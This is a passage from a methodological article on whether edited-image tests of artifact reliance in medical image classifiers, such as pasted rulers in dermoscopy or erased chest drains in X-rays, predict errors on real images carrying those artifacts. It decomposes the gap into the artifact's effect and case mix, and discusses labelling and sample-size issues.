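# Do edited-image tests of artifact reliance predict errors on real images that carry the artifact?

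## Two ways to test whether a classifier relies on an artifact

A medical image classifier takes a picture, such as a close-up of a mole or a chest X-ray, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Many of these pictures also contain artifacts, which are things that are not signs of the disease, such as a dermatologist's ruler beside the mole, a pen mark on the skin, or a plastic tube in the chest. Reliance is the degree to which the classifier's prediction depends on the artifact itself.

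Researchers have two ways to test whether a classifier relies on an artifact. In an edited-image test, they add the artifact to a picture, or erase it, and see how the prediction changes. In a natural-subgroup test, they collect real, unedited pictures that carry the artifact and count the classifier's errors on them. The first test may not predict the result of the second. A model that changes its answer when someone pastes a ruler into a picture might not fail on real pictures with rulers, because a good edit changes only the ruler, whereas real patients whose moles were measured may differ from other patients in many ways.

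### Where the artifacts come from

Dermoscopy means photographing the skin through a magnifying lens with its own light, often with gel between lens and skin. Dermatologists use it to catch melanoma early. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the usual artifacts into seven categories: hair, dark corners (where the round lens leaves the edge of the picture unlit), gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and coloured adhesive patches. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) counts 9,187 images with dark corners, 3,445 with rulers and 621 with ink marks in the ISIC 2019 training set, a public collection of 25,331 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration.

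The best-known artifact on chest X-rays is the chest drain, a tube used to treat pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. The drain lets the air out, and it shows up clearly on the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists drains among the artifacts known to cause problems, along with the markers that distinguish the patient's left side from the right.

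Artifacts matter mainly because they don't occur at random. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) gives these examples: clinicians put drains into patients with a pneumothorax, draw ink circles around lesions they find suspicious, and use rulers to measure those lesions. A classifier in training can therefore reduce its error by detecting the drain instead of the collapsed lung. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model learns an easy pattern that predicts the label in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A classifier that detects drains can perform very well on a hospital's archived images and still miss a pneumothorax in a patient who has just arrived and has no drain yet.

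The clinical explanation for an artifact does not always predict whether it will raise or lower a classifier's melanoma scores, though. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled the seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and found only modest correlations with malignancy. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.10 for rulers, as expected, but −0.07 for ink marks and −0.13 for patches, so ink marks and patches were somewhat more common on harmless lesions. A model trained on those images might, if anything, learn to treat ink as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Yet *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* describes an earlier study of other models in which skin markings raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles. To know which way an artifact will shift a classifier's scores, one has to examine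 that classifier's training data or test the classifier.

### An edited-image test: rulers pasted beside moles

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier that was already on the market. They digitally added scale bars (small rulers) of six designs to clean images of 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas and 107 harmless moles. Each lesion appeared once without a bar and once with each design.

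Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. On the clean images, the classifier caught 20 of the 23 melanomas, a sensitivity of 87.0%, and cleared 94 of the 107 moles, a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six scale bars cut specificity to between zero and 43.9%, and with the worst bar the classifier called every harmless mole a melanoma. Sensitivity hardly changed, which is consistent with the bars pushing scores towards "melanoma", because most of the melanomas already scored on that side.

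Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as melanoma, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often written AUC) does not. AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy case in which the diseased case gets the higher score, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.953 on the clean images, and only two scale bars lowered it significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520. So at least two bars ruined specificity without clearly damaging the ranking, presumably because they raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike, and AUROC alone would not have revealed their effect.

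The edited-image effect is the average change in a classifier's predictions or accuracy that an edit produces. The edit can insert an artifact, such as a ruler, into a clean image or remove one from an image that has it. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes removal in radiographs, where a generative model erases a pacemaker or a drain without changing the diagnosis, and the researcher compares the classifier's predictions on the two versions. A large difference is evidence of shortcut learning. *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) uses an image generator to insert single artifacts into skin images.

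Winkler and colleagues recommended keeping scale bars out of images meant for a classifier unless specific countermeasures are in place. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) consider it highly unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits, and add that doing so might make dermatologists worse at their work. If they are right, classifiers will keep receiving real images with rulers, so their performance on those images matters.

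### A natural-subgroup test: real radiographs with drains

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) compared how well classifiers detected pneumothorax in real, unedited images with and without a visible drain. The classifiers were trained on CheXpert, a public collection of about 224,000 chest radiographs. One test set combined 300 pneumothorax images that had a drain with 300 images that had neither pneumothorax nor drain. Another used 300 pneumothorax images without a drain in place of those with one. After training on 24,000 images, the classifiers reached a mean AUROC of 0.85 on the set with drains and 0.77 on the set without. On radiographs from another public collection, NIH-CXR14, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66.

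This method measures errors on real patients' radiographs, which is its advantage, but the drain may not account for the whole difference. A patient with a drain has already had treatment, and may also be sicker, lie in bed for the picture, or have other tubes and wires in view. Any of these could make the radiograph easier or harder to classify. Such differences, apart from the artifact itself, are called the case mix. They affect the result of a natural-subgroup test even if the classifier ignores the drain completely.

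The choice of patients to compare also matters. A classifier that treats a drain as proof of pneumothorax will be right about pneumothorax patients who have a drain, miss some who don't, and raise a false alarm for anyone who has a drain but no pneumothorax. Average accuracy over all patients can hide this pattern because the gains offset the losses. The usual quantity here is therefore the natural gap within one diagnosis, which is accuracy on real images with the artifact minus accuracy on real images without it, among patients who all have the disease or all lack it. Each combination of artifact status and diagnosis is a cell. Drains and pneumothorax give four cells, but the test sets that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used have no images in the cell needed to detect the false alarms, where a drain is present without pneumothorax.

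### What "trap set" means

A trap set is a test set in which the artifact points to the wrong diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues introduced the term to the dermoscopy literature in 2020, reasoning that a model that has learned the artifact will "fall into the trap". They built theirs by splitting a collection of real images so that the correlation between rulers and malignancy, 0.10 overall, became 0.41 in the training set and −0.67 in the test set.

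*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for one published split of this kind. Percentages are shares of the benign or malignant images in that part of the split.

| Artifact | Training, benign | Training, malignant | Test, benign | Test, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 446 (31%) | 295 (81%) | 529 (86%) | 13 (8%) |
| Hair | 1,045 (72%) | 147 (41%) | 209 (34%) | 116 (75%) |
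| Ink | 57 (4%) | 63 (17%) | 322 (52%) | 0 |
| Patches | 111 (8%) | 2 (1%) | 74 (12%) | 0 |

A model that learned from the training images to associate rulers with cancer will be tested on hundreds of harmless moles with rulers and only 13 malignant lesions with one. The correlation between hair and cancer also reverses, from negative to positive. The correlation for patches does not reverse, and no re-split of the existing images could reverse it convincingly, because the whole collection contains only two malignant images with a patch. Ordinary models do little better than chance on such a test set, but because several artifacts reverse together, a bad score does not show which of them the model relied on.

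Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, later made the strength of the reversal adjustable, from 0 for a random split to 1 for the most biased one. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) points out that changing the setting also changes which images are in the training and test sets. A drop in score between two settings may therefore come partly from harder images.

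Editing can produce the same kind of reversal. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) gave each of five radiograph labels its own symbol and, during training, stamped the symbols mostly on images where the labels were true. In one group of test sets, a label's symbol was stamped on every image where that label was false. These are trap sets, which the paper calls "Adversarial". *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) superimposes an imitation light reflection on every picture in a skin test set and calls the set "poisoned". This set is only partly a trap, because the reflection may point to the correct class for some of the lesions.

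The term "trap set" has a narrow sense, real images re-split so that the correlation reverses, and a broad sense that also includes edited images. The 2020 paper is compatible with the broad sense, since it introduces the term for artificially biased sets in general before it describes its own. But equal scores on a real trap set and an edited one would not mean the same thing. On the edited set, a researcher can compare each stamped radiograph with its unstamped original. The benign lesions with rulers in a real trap set have no such originals, so a model may do badly on them because of the ruler or because the lesions are difficult.

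### Why researchers want edited images to stand in for real ones

Natural-subgroup tests are laborious because public image collections seldom come with artifact labels. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues had to produce 141,477 labels, seven for each of 20,211 images. For Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, two data science students searched CheXpert until they had found 300 pneumothorax images with a drain.

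Even with artifact labels, a test on real images may have too few of the most informative ones, those that show the artifact without the diagnosis or the diagnosis without the artifact. These images are scarce wherever the shortcut works, because if they were common, the artifact would predict the diagnosis poorly and the classifier would gain little by learning it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a CheXpert test set of 100 patients, 25 for each combination of drain and pneumothorax. One patient changes the accuracy in a group of 25 by four percentage points, so a gap of that size between groups of real images could be due to chance.

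Editing can produce many images with the artifact from a set of clean ones. Winkler and colleagues used 107 clean mole images to make 107 with a ruler, and another 107 for each additional ruler design. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, editing also provides the same case with and without the artifact, which natural data lack.

A pasted ruler may not affect the classifier as a real one does. For example, a superimposed scale bar may be more prominent than many of the rulers in a real subgroup, since Gómez-Martínez and colleagues count an image as having a ruler even if it shows only one graduation mark at the border. Researchers can check this by running both tests on the same classifier and comparing the results. However, they most want a substitute for real images when a combination of diagnosis and artifact has few or none, which is too few for this comparison. The evidence has to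 come from combinations with many real images, such as the 975 benign lesions with rulers in the collection that Bissoto and colleagues labelled. Applying the result to a rare combination, such as malignant lesions with patches, of which there are two, requires a further argument.

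## What each test measures and when the two should match

Suppose a researcher runs both tests on one classifier and gets −0.25 from the real images and −0.10 from the edited ones. The two numbers are averages over different images, so the gap between them does not necessarily mean that the tests disagree.

### Three quantities for each diagnosis

Fix a classifier, a cut-off and one diagnosis, and write acc(g, v) for the share of images that the classifier gets right. The letter g stands for the group an image comes from: 1 for carriers, the images that clinicians took with the artifact in view, and 0 for non-carriers. The letter v stands for the version that the classifier receives: 1 if it shows the artifact and 0 if it doesn't. So acc(1, 0) is the accuracy on carriers with the artifact gone. Three differences matter:

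- natural gap = acc(1, 1) − acc(0, 0)
- removal effect = acc(1, 1) − acc(1, 0)
- insertion effect = acc(0, 1) − acc(0, 0)

The edited-image effect has two forms, the removal effect and the insertion effect. All three differences are accuracy with the artifact minus accuracy without it, so a negative number means the classifier does worse when the artifact is present. If erasing rulers raises accuracy by 0.10, the removal effect is −0.10.

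Each diagnosis has its own three numbers, so gains in one cannot hide losses in the other. Acc is specificity for harmless moles and sensitivity for melanomas.

Researchers can find acc(1, 1) and acc(0, 0) by counting errors on real images. The other two accuracies concern pictures that nobody took, which are counterfactuals in the terms of *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, and no amount of unedited data contains them. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) similarly distinguishes between sampling images that have an attribute and changing that attribute in a particular image while everything else stays the same.

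"Everything else" means the rest of the picture. The removal effect therefore measures how the visible drain changes the classifier's prediction, not how the drain affected the lung. Erasing a drain from a radiograph doesn't show the patient before treatment, when the lung may have been more collapsed.

### Splitting the natural gap into the artifact's effect and case mix

To see how the natural gap relates to the removal effect, subtract acc(1, 0) from the gap and add it back:

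acc(1, 1) − acc(0, 0) = [acc(1, 1) − acc(1, 0)] + [acc(1, 0) − acc(0, 0)]

natural gap = removal effect + case-mix difference

The removal effect compares carriers with themselves, with and without the artifact. The case-mix difference compares carriers with non-carriers when neither group shows the artifact. The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the same identity for treatments and social programmes, and uses the term "selection bias" for the case-mix difference. To explain why models get worse in new settings, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) similarly divide a change in average error into a part due to different cases and a part due to a changed relation between cases and outcomes.

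Take an invented classifier and benign lesions only. The table gives its specificity.

| Benign lesions | Ruler in the picture | No ruler in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed with a ruler | 0.60 (real) | 0.70 (ruler erased) |
| Photographed without a ruler | 0.65 (ruler inserted) | 0.85 (real) |

The natural gap is 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25. The removal effect is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, and the case-mix difference is 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15.

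The classifier misdiagnoses 40 of every 100 harmless lesions with a ruler and 15 of every 100 without one. A clinic might ban rulers to prevent the 25 extra errors, but if the edits are accurate, the ban would prevent only 10 of them. The other 15 would remain because the lesions that dermatologists choose to measure are harder to classify even without a ruler, perhaps because they are larger or more irregular.

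Case mix can also hide an artifact's effect. If the lesions with rulers had been easier than the others by 0.10, instead of harder by 0.15, the natural gap would have been zero, and a natural-subgroup test would have missed the ruler's effect.

### What an imperfect edit does to the split

The 0.70 in the table is the accuracy on images from which software erased the ruler. Had the ruler never been there, the accuracy on those lesions might have been different. Call the difference e, the editing error: accuracy on the edited images minus the true acc(1, 0). Then

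measured removal effect = removal effect − e

measured case-mix difference = case-mix difference + e

The editing error cancels when the two parts are added. Suppose a perfect eraser would have given a specificity of 0.75, but smudges left by the real one lower it by 0.05, so that e = −0.05. The true removal effect is then −0.15 and the true case-mix difference is −0.10. The researcher instead measures a removal effect of −0.10 and a case-mix difference of −0.15, but the total is −0.25 either way. Since the parts would add up to the natural gap with any edit, the matching total is no evidence that the edit worked.

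A control edit gives a rough idea of e. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) erased coloured patches from dermoscopy images by inpainting, in which a model fills a masked area with plausible skin. When they also inpainted random ellipses in images that had no patch, their classifier's specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559 and its sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870. The artificial skin seems to have shifted predictions towards "benign", so e may differ in sign between diagnoses. These figures only roughly indicate the error on images that did have patches, partly because some ellipses covered part of the lesion.

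Editing errors can be more systematic if the editor has learned the correlation under study. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) warns that an image generator trained on street scenes may add cars when a researcher asks for bicycles, because the two often appear together. An editor trained on radiographs might likewise erase some of the pneumothorax along with the drain. The classifier would then miss more cases after the edit, e would be negative, and the drain would appear to help the classifier more than it does.

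### Why insertion and removal give different answers

In the table, erasing rulers gives an effect of −0.10 and inserting them gives −0.20. Both figures could be correct, because the removal effect is averaged over lesions that dermatologists photographed with a ruler and the insertion effect over lesions they photographed without one.

Insertion and removal can give different results even if the classifier responds to a ruler in the same way in every picture. Suppose a ruler always adds 0.10 to the melanoma score, and the cut-off is 0.50. The ruler then causes an error only on harmless lesions that would score between 0.40 and 0.50 without it, because those above 0.50 are already errors. If 10% of the lesions with rulers fall in that band, and 20% of the others do, the ruler's measured effect is −0.10 in the removal test and −0.20 in the insertion test. A difference between the two results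 therefore doesn't by itself show that one of the edits failed.

The insertion effect has its own version of the identity:

natural gap = insertion effect + [acc(1, 1) − acc(0, 1)]

The bracketed term is again a case-mix difference, but now both groups show the artifact. In the example, this difference is 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05, and the full gap is −0.20 − 0.05 = −0.25. Case mix therefore accounts for 0.15 of the gap by one calculation and 0.05 by the other. Both calculations are correct, so a study that reports "the share of the gap due to the artifact" has to state which one it used.

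In principle, the two effects could have opposite signs. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a textbook chapter, imagines ten COVID-19 patients and a doctor who knows how long each would live with and without a ventilator. The doctor ventilates the five who will benefit, and they gain 4.4 years on average. Ventilation would have shortened the lives of the other five by 3.2 years on average. Yet the ventilated patients live 0.4 years less on average than the others, because they were sicker to begin with. Such a stark reversal seems unlikely with skin lesions, because dermatologists don't choose which ones to measure by how a classifier will react to the ruler. But they do choose by size and suspicion, and both could affect how close a lesion's score is to the cut-off.

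Goyal and colleagues define a single figure for all images, the causal concept effect, as a classifier's average output if every image had the concept (here, the artifact) minus its average output if none did. When applied to accuracy within one diagnosis, it is a weighted average of the removal and insertion effects. If 40% of the benign lesions in the example have rulers, the causal concept effect is 0.4 × (−0.10) + 0.6 × (−0.20) = −0.16, which differs from both effects and from the natural gap.

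The removal effect is usually more useful than the insertion effect for comparison with the natural gap, because it is measured on the images where the classifier makes its real errors. The insertion effect is better suited to predicting what would happen if the artifact spread to images that now lack it. Researchers can't always choose which effect to measure. Nauta and colleagues, for example, had no malignant images with patches, so they measured removal on benign lesions and insertion on malignant ones. Their results can't be used to compare removal with insertion, because the diagnosis differed too.

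### When the natural gap equals the edited-image effect

The natural gap equals the true removal effect when the case-mix difference is zero. For a measured edited-image effect to match it for the right reasons, several conditions have to hold:

- **Same comparison.** Both tests use the same classifier, cut-off, diagnosis and measure of performance.
- **Equal difficulty.** Apart from the artifact, the classifier finds carriers and non-carriers equally hard. For removal this has to be true with the artifact absent from both groups, and for insertion with it present in both.
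- **A clean edit.** Erasing takes out the whole artifact, inserting covers nothing of diagnostic value, and neither changes anything else that affects the prediction.
- **A realistic artifact.** Inserted artifacts resemble the ones in the natural subgroup in design, size, position and prominence.

In clinical data, images with and without an artifact usually aren't equally difficult to classify, because clinicians don't use rulers and drains at random. If dermatologists tossed a coin to decide whether to lay down a ruler, the two groups would be equally difficult apart from chance differences. With clean, realistic edits, the natural gap, removal effect and insertion effect would then all be the same. The classifier that Nauta and colleagues tested had a specificity of 0.788 on benign images from which they had erased a patch, against 0.537 on benign images that never had one. They suggest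 that patches may occur more often beside lesions that are clearly benign. An editing error could account for some of the difference in specificity, but their control edit changed specificity by only 0.022.

Comparing carriers and non-carriers with lesions of the same size and type removes the case-mix difference within each such group if the two are equally hard to classify, though the difference remains in the data as a whole. This works only where both kinds of image exist. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, when units of some kind always receive a treatment, their outcome without it may not be well defined. If a hospital drains every large pneumothorax before the next radiograph, it has no real drain-free follow-up images of such patients to check the edited ones against.

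It is also hard to guarantee that an inserted artifact is realistic, because artifacts such as rulers vary in design. The potential-outcomes approach assumes that everyone who receives a treatment receives the same one, with no "hidden variation in treatment" (*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, 2024). The six scale bars that Winkler and colleagues tested had very different effects, so the effect of inserting one design need not match the gap in a natural subgroup that contains many. Goyal and colleagues account for this by defining a concept's effect as dependent on the process that makes the images. Pasting a fixed picture of a car into a street scene is a different process from photographing a street with a car in it.

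The measured removal effect can also match the natural gap when the conditions fail. If the case-mix difference is −0.15 and the editing error is +0.15, the two will be equal, so a single match for one classifier in one diagnosis could be luck.

One result links the two tests without any measurement of case mix. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider classifiers whose output for any given image would not change if the artifact were added or removed. They prove that if the label causes the image's features, as a disease causes its visible signs, such a classifier's output is statistically independent of the artifact within each label. So a classifier that ignores rulers should have no natural gap among benign lesions or among melanomas. The proof assumes that only the diagnosis connects the artifact with the rest of the image.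 Lesion size breaks that assumption if large lesions look different and are more often photographed with rulers. A classifier that ignores rulers can then still have a gap, which comes from the difference in case mix.

As Veitch and colleagues point out, a classifier can also show no gap and still depend on the artifact. This can happen when an omitted common cause affects both the artifact and the image, as in the earlier example where easier lesions offset the ruler's effect.

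### Two cautions, and how far each one goes

A natural gap alone cannot establish that a classifier uses the artifact, as *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* points out in arguing for edited images. Research on fairness between patient groups supports this. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyse "presentation shift", in which a disease is equally common in two groups but looks different in each. Even the best possible model for such data may have different sensitivity and specificity in the two groups. The same reasoning applies if melanomas photographed with a ruler tend to be larger than those photographed without one. For researchers who compare groups, Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating the causal assumptions behind the comparison and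 adding analyses that control for differences between the groups, such as weighted estimates of performance.

The gap matters in practice whatever its cause. If specificity is 0.60 on images with rulers, 40% of the benign lesions in those images trigger a false alarm. A clinic needs that figure to decide whether to trust the classifier on such images. The removal effect is needed to decide whether to ban rulers or retrain the classifier to ignore them.

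In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) note that a change in performance on edited images does not necessarily indicate real-world performance, because the edits may be poor. This concern is about e in the notation above, and it is a reason to check the edits. If control edits barely change the predictions, a large drop in performance after the artifact is inserted remains good evidence of reliance. But even a perfect edit gives the artifact's effect only on the images that the researcher edited, and the error rate on real images that carry the artifact also depends on case mix. In the ruler example, someone who had only the clean images and a perfect insertion tool would predict a specificity of 0.65 for real lesions with rulers, when the actual figure is 0.60.

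### Changes in probability, flips and changes in accuracy

Studies of edited images report their results in at least three ways, which can make the same experiment look very different. The mean change in predicted probability can be signed, so that rises and falls offset each other, or absolute, so that they don't. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted diagnosis changes. The change in accuracy is the share of predictions that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong.

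A large change in predicted probability can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose 100 harmless lesions all have a melanoma score of 0.10, and adding a ruler raises every score to 0.45. The mean change is 0.35, but with a cut-off of 0.50 no prediction changes and specificity stays at 1. The classifier relies on the ruler, but that reliance causes no errors on these lesions. If the lesions had started at 0.20, the same increase would have made every prediction wrong.

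Flips in opposite directions can also cancel out. If an edit turns 15 of 100 correct predictions into errors and corrects 15 errors in a second group of 100 predictions, the flip rate over all 200 is 15%, but accuracy does not change.

Nauta and colleagues report all three measures. When they erased patches from benign images, the mean absolute change in predicted probability was 0.268. With their cut-off of 0.4, 21.1% of predictions flipped and specificity fell by 0.211, from 0.999 to 0.788, as expected if every flip was from right to wrong. They then retrained the classifier on images without patches and inserted patches into malignant images. The mean change in probability was smaller (0.206), but the flip rate was higher (33.5%). This classifier's scores for malignant lesions with inserted patches lay closer to the cut-off, so smaller changes in probability could flip more predictions.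 Sensitivity fell by 0.327, from 0.839 to 0.512, slightly less than the flip rate, presumably because a few predictions flipped from wrong to right.

Only some of these measures have a counterpart on real images. Flip rate and mean absolute change in probability do not, because they require two versions of the same image. A researcher can compare the change in accuracy after editing with the accuracy gap between groups of real images, or the signed change in average score with the difference in average score between those groups. A flip rate of 33.5% is therefore not comparable with a natural gap of −0.25.

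## Preparing a real and an edited test set that can be compared

Most of the work of preparing the two test sets goes into the real images, because finding more patients is harder than making more edits.

### Annotating the artifact

Annotators record whether each real image shows the artifact, how large it is and where it lies. The images that show it form the natural subgroup. The researcher later uses the recorded sizes and positions to make inserted artifacts resemble real ones.

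A mask, which marks the artifact's pixels, captures all three. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* supplies masks for the ISIC 2019 images. People drew the masks for ink and dark corners, and a neural network drew those for hair and rulers. On one of the collections within ISIC 2019, the network classified 98% of pixels correctly, but its Jaccard index (the area the predicted and true masks share, divided by the area either one covers) was only 0.65. The network's masks are probably good enough to find a ruler but not to measure it precisely. The release also puts hair and rulers in the same mask, so measuring a ruler requires separating them first.

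At least two people should label a sample of images independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 90% of images and would agree on 64% by chance, kappa is 0.26 / 0.36 = 0.72. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, also report a kappa of 0.72 between their own chest drain labels and those in PadChest, a Spanish public collection. For tracheostomy tubes, which enter the windpipe through the neck, kappa was 0.91. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, found the highest agreement for rulers and the lowest for a catch-all category of other artifacts.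 Because agreement varies this much between artifacts, each one needs its own kappa.

Damgaard and Eriksen, who labelled the drains for Cheplygina and colleagues, had no medical training. They rated their certainty about each image, and the team kept only the 3,543 of 3,709 images on which both were certain. The students who labelled CheXpert for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also discarded images they could not agree on. This makes the labels cleaner, but the discarded images probably include many of the faintest drains. If so, the natural subgroup contains too many conspicuous drains, and the edited set should match it. Cheplygina and colleagues also warn against using non-expert labels alone to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

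### How wrong labels shrink the natural gap

Let α be the share of labelled carriers that don't actually have the artifact, and β the share of labelled non-carriers that do. If mislabelled images are typical of the group they really belong to, then

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

If a₁ is the true accuracy on carriers and a₀ is the true accuracy on non-carriers, then accuracy is (1 − α)a₁ + αa₀ on images labelled as carriers and βa₁ + (1 − β)a₀ on images labelled as non-carriers. Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) used a similar identity for differences between demographic groups, and *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) gives it in the form above.

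False alarms distort the measured gap most when the artifact is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 benign lesion images contain a ruler, and an annotator misses 20% of the rulers and reports one in 5% of the other images. The annotator labels 125 images as carriers, but 45 of those have no ruler, so α is 0.36. Of the 875 images labelled as non-carriers, 20 have a ruler, so β is about 0.02. A true gap of −0.25 would then be measured as about −0.15.

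The formula can fail if the mislabelled images are unusual. Annotators tend to miss faint rulers, which may barely affect the classifier. The images labelled as having rulers are then mostly ones with prominent rulers, and the measured gap could exceed the true one.

Automatic labels need the same scrutiny. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used manual drain labels for NIH-CXR14 radiographs with pneumothorax, but a drain detector's output for those without. When they looked at five images, three that the detector had labelled "no drain" showed a small drain. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but wrong labels may partly explain why AUROC in that study was only 0.028 higher with drains than without.

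### Finding artifacts that nobody has annotated

Annotators can only label artifacts that someone has thought of. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used clustering to search for others. They trained a classifier to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then sorted the images into 15 groups based on the classifier's predictions and on features a general-purpose image model extracted. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and imaging view.

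Inspection showed that one of the worst clusters, with an accuracy of 0.76, contained many images with pacemakers. Only 200 of the 22,281 test images had pacemaker labels, but these were enough to show the association. To test the method on known artifacts, the researchers added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to images so that both correlated with the disease. The clusters separated all four combinations of the two artifacts. Both artifacts were designed to affect the classifier strongly, so this result doesn't show that clustering would find one with a subtle effect.

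The accuracy gaps between clusters are not natural gaps. The share of patients with cardiomegaly ranged from 8% to 61% across the clusters, which affects accuracy by itself. The classifier's own predictions also helped to define the clusters. One cluster consisted almost entirely of positive predictions, so its sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity 0.02. Any classifier would score about the same on a cluster of its own positive predictions. Clustering is more useful for suggesting what to annotate. Once someone has recognised the pacemakers, annotators can label them throughout the test set, and the researcher can compute the natural gap from those labels.

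Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues also retrained the classifier to do better on the group with many pacemakers. Its average of sensitivity and specificity on the 200 labelled images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, which could be due to chance in a sample of that size.

### Counting the images in each cell

With labels for both the artifact and the diagnosis, the researcher can fill in the table of cells. These are the counts for the NIH-CXR14 test set that Pedersen and colleagues used:

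| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 1,692 | 10,494 |
| No drain | 973 | 12,437 |

All four cells are large, but the right-hand column depends on the drain detector. The detector found a drain in 46% of the radiographs without pneumothorax. That seems high and may mean that it produced false positives as well as missing drains.

If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the 95% interval for its accuracy in a cell of n images is about ±1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). The natural gap compares two cells, so its interval is wider.

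| Images per cell | Interval for accuracy in one cell | Interval for the gap between two cells |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | ±22 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±6 points |

A researcher can't distinguish a natural gap of −0.10 from zero with 100 images per cell. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied intervals across 24 imaging tasks. They found that reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending partly on the performance measure.

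The simple formula, the Wald interval, is unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. If a classifier gets all 25 images in a cell right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 87% to 100%. This matters for artifacts because accuracy can be almost perfect in the cells where a shortcut helps. Both formulas assume independent images. Several radiographs of one patient are not independent, so it is safer to compute the interval by repeatedly resampling patients, keeping all of each patient's images together.

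Edited-image effects usually have narrower intervals than gaps between groups of real images, because each image is compared with its own edited version. Suppose erasing the ruler from 100 images corrects 12 errors and causes 2. The removal effect is −0.10, with an interval of about ±7 points, compared with ±11 points for a gap between two groups of 100 real images. The number of real images therefore tends to limit how precise the comparison can be.

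If a cell is empty, nobody can test agreement there. Nauta and colleagues had coloured patches in 8,973 benign images, 46% of the total, but in no malignant ones, so the effect they measured by inserting patches into malignant images remains an untested prediction about malignant images with real patches. Pooling the two diagnoses wouldn't help, since every image with a real patch would still be benign. The researcher can either collect images for the empty cell or limit the claim of agreement to the other cells. A nearly empty cell is not much better, because it may hold too few images to compute an interval. Pedersen and colleagues had this problem with one make of scanner in PadChest, for which they had only four test images with pneumothorax.

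### Can generated images stand in for a small cell?

Some researchers generate whole images to make up for missing patients. Unlike edits, these images have no real original to compare with. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested this on COVID-19 in chest CT, with subgroups defined by age and sex rather than by artifacts.

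They used a large real test set of 71,037 slices (cross-sectional images) as the reference. They then checked which of two other test sets came closer to it: a small real set of 16,761 slices, such as a hospital might have, or a set of 71,037 synthetic slices with the same mix of patients as the reference. They repeated the comparison with five classifiers and five synthetic sets.

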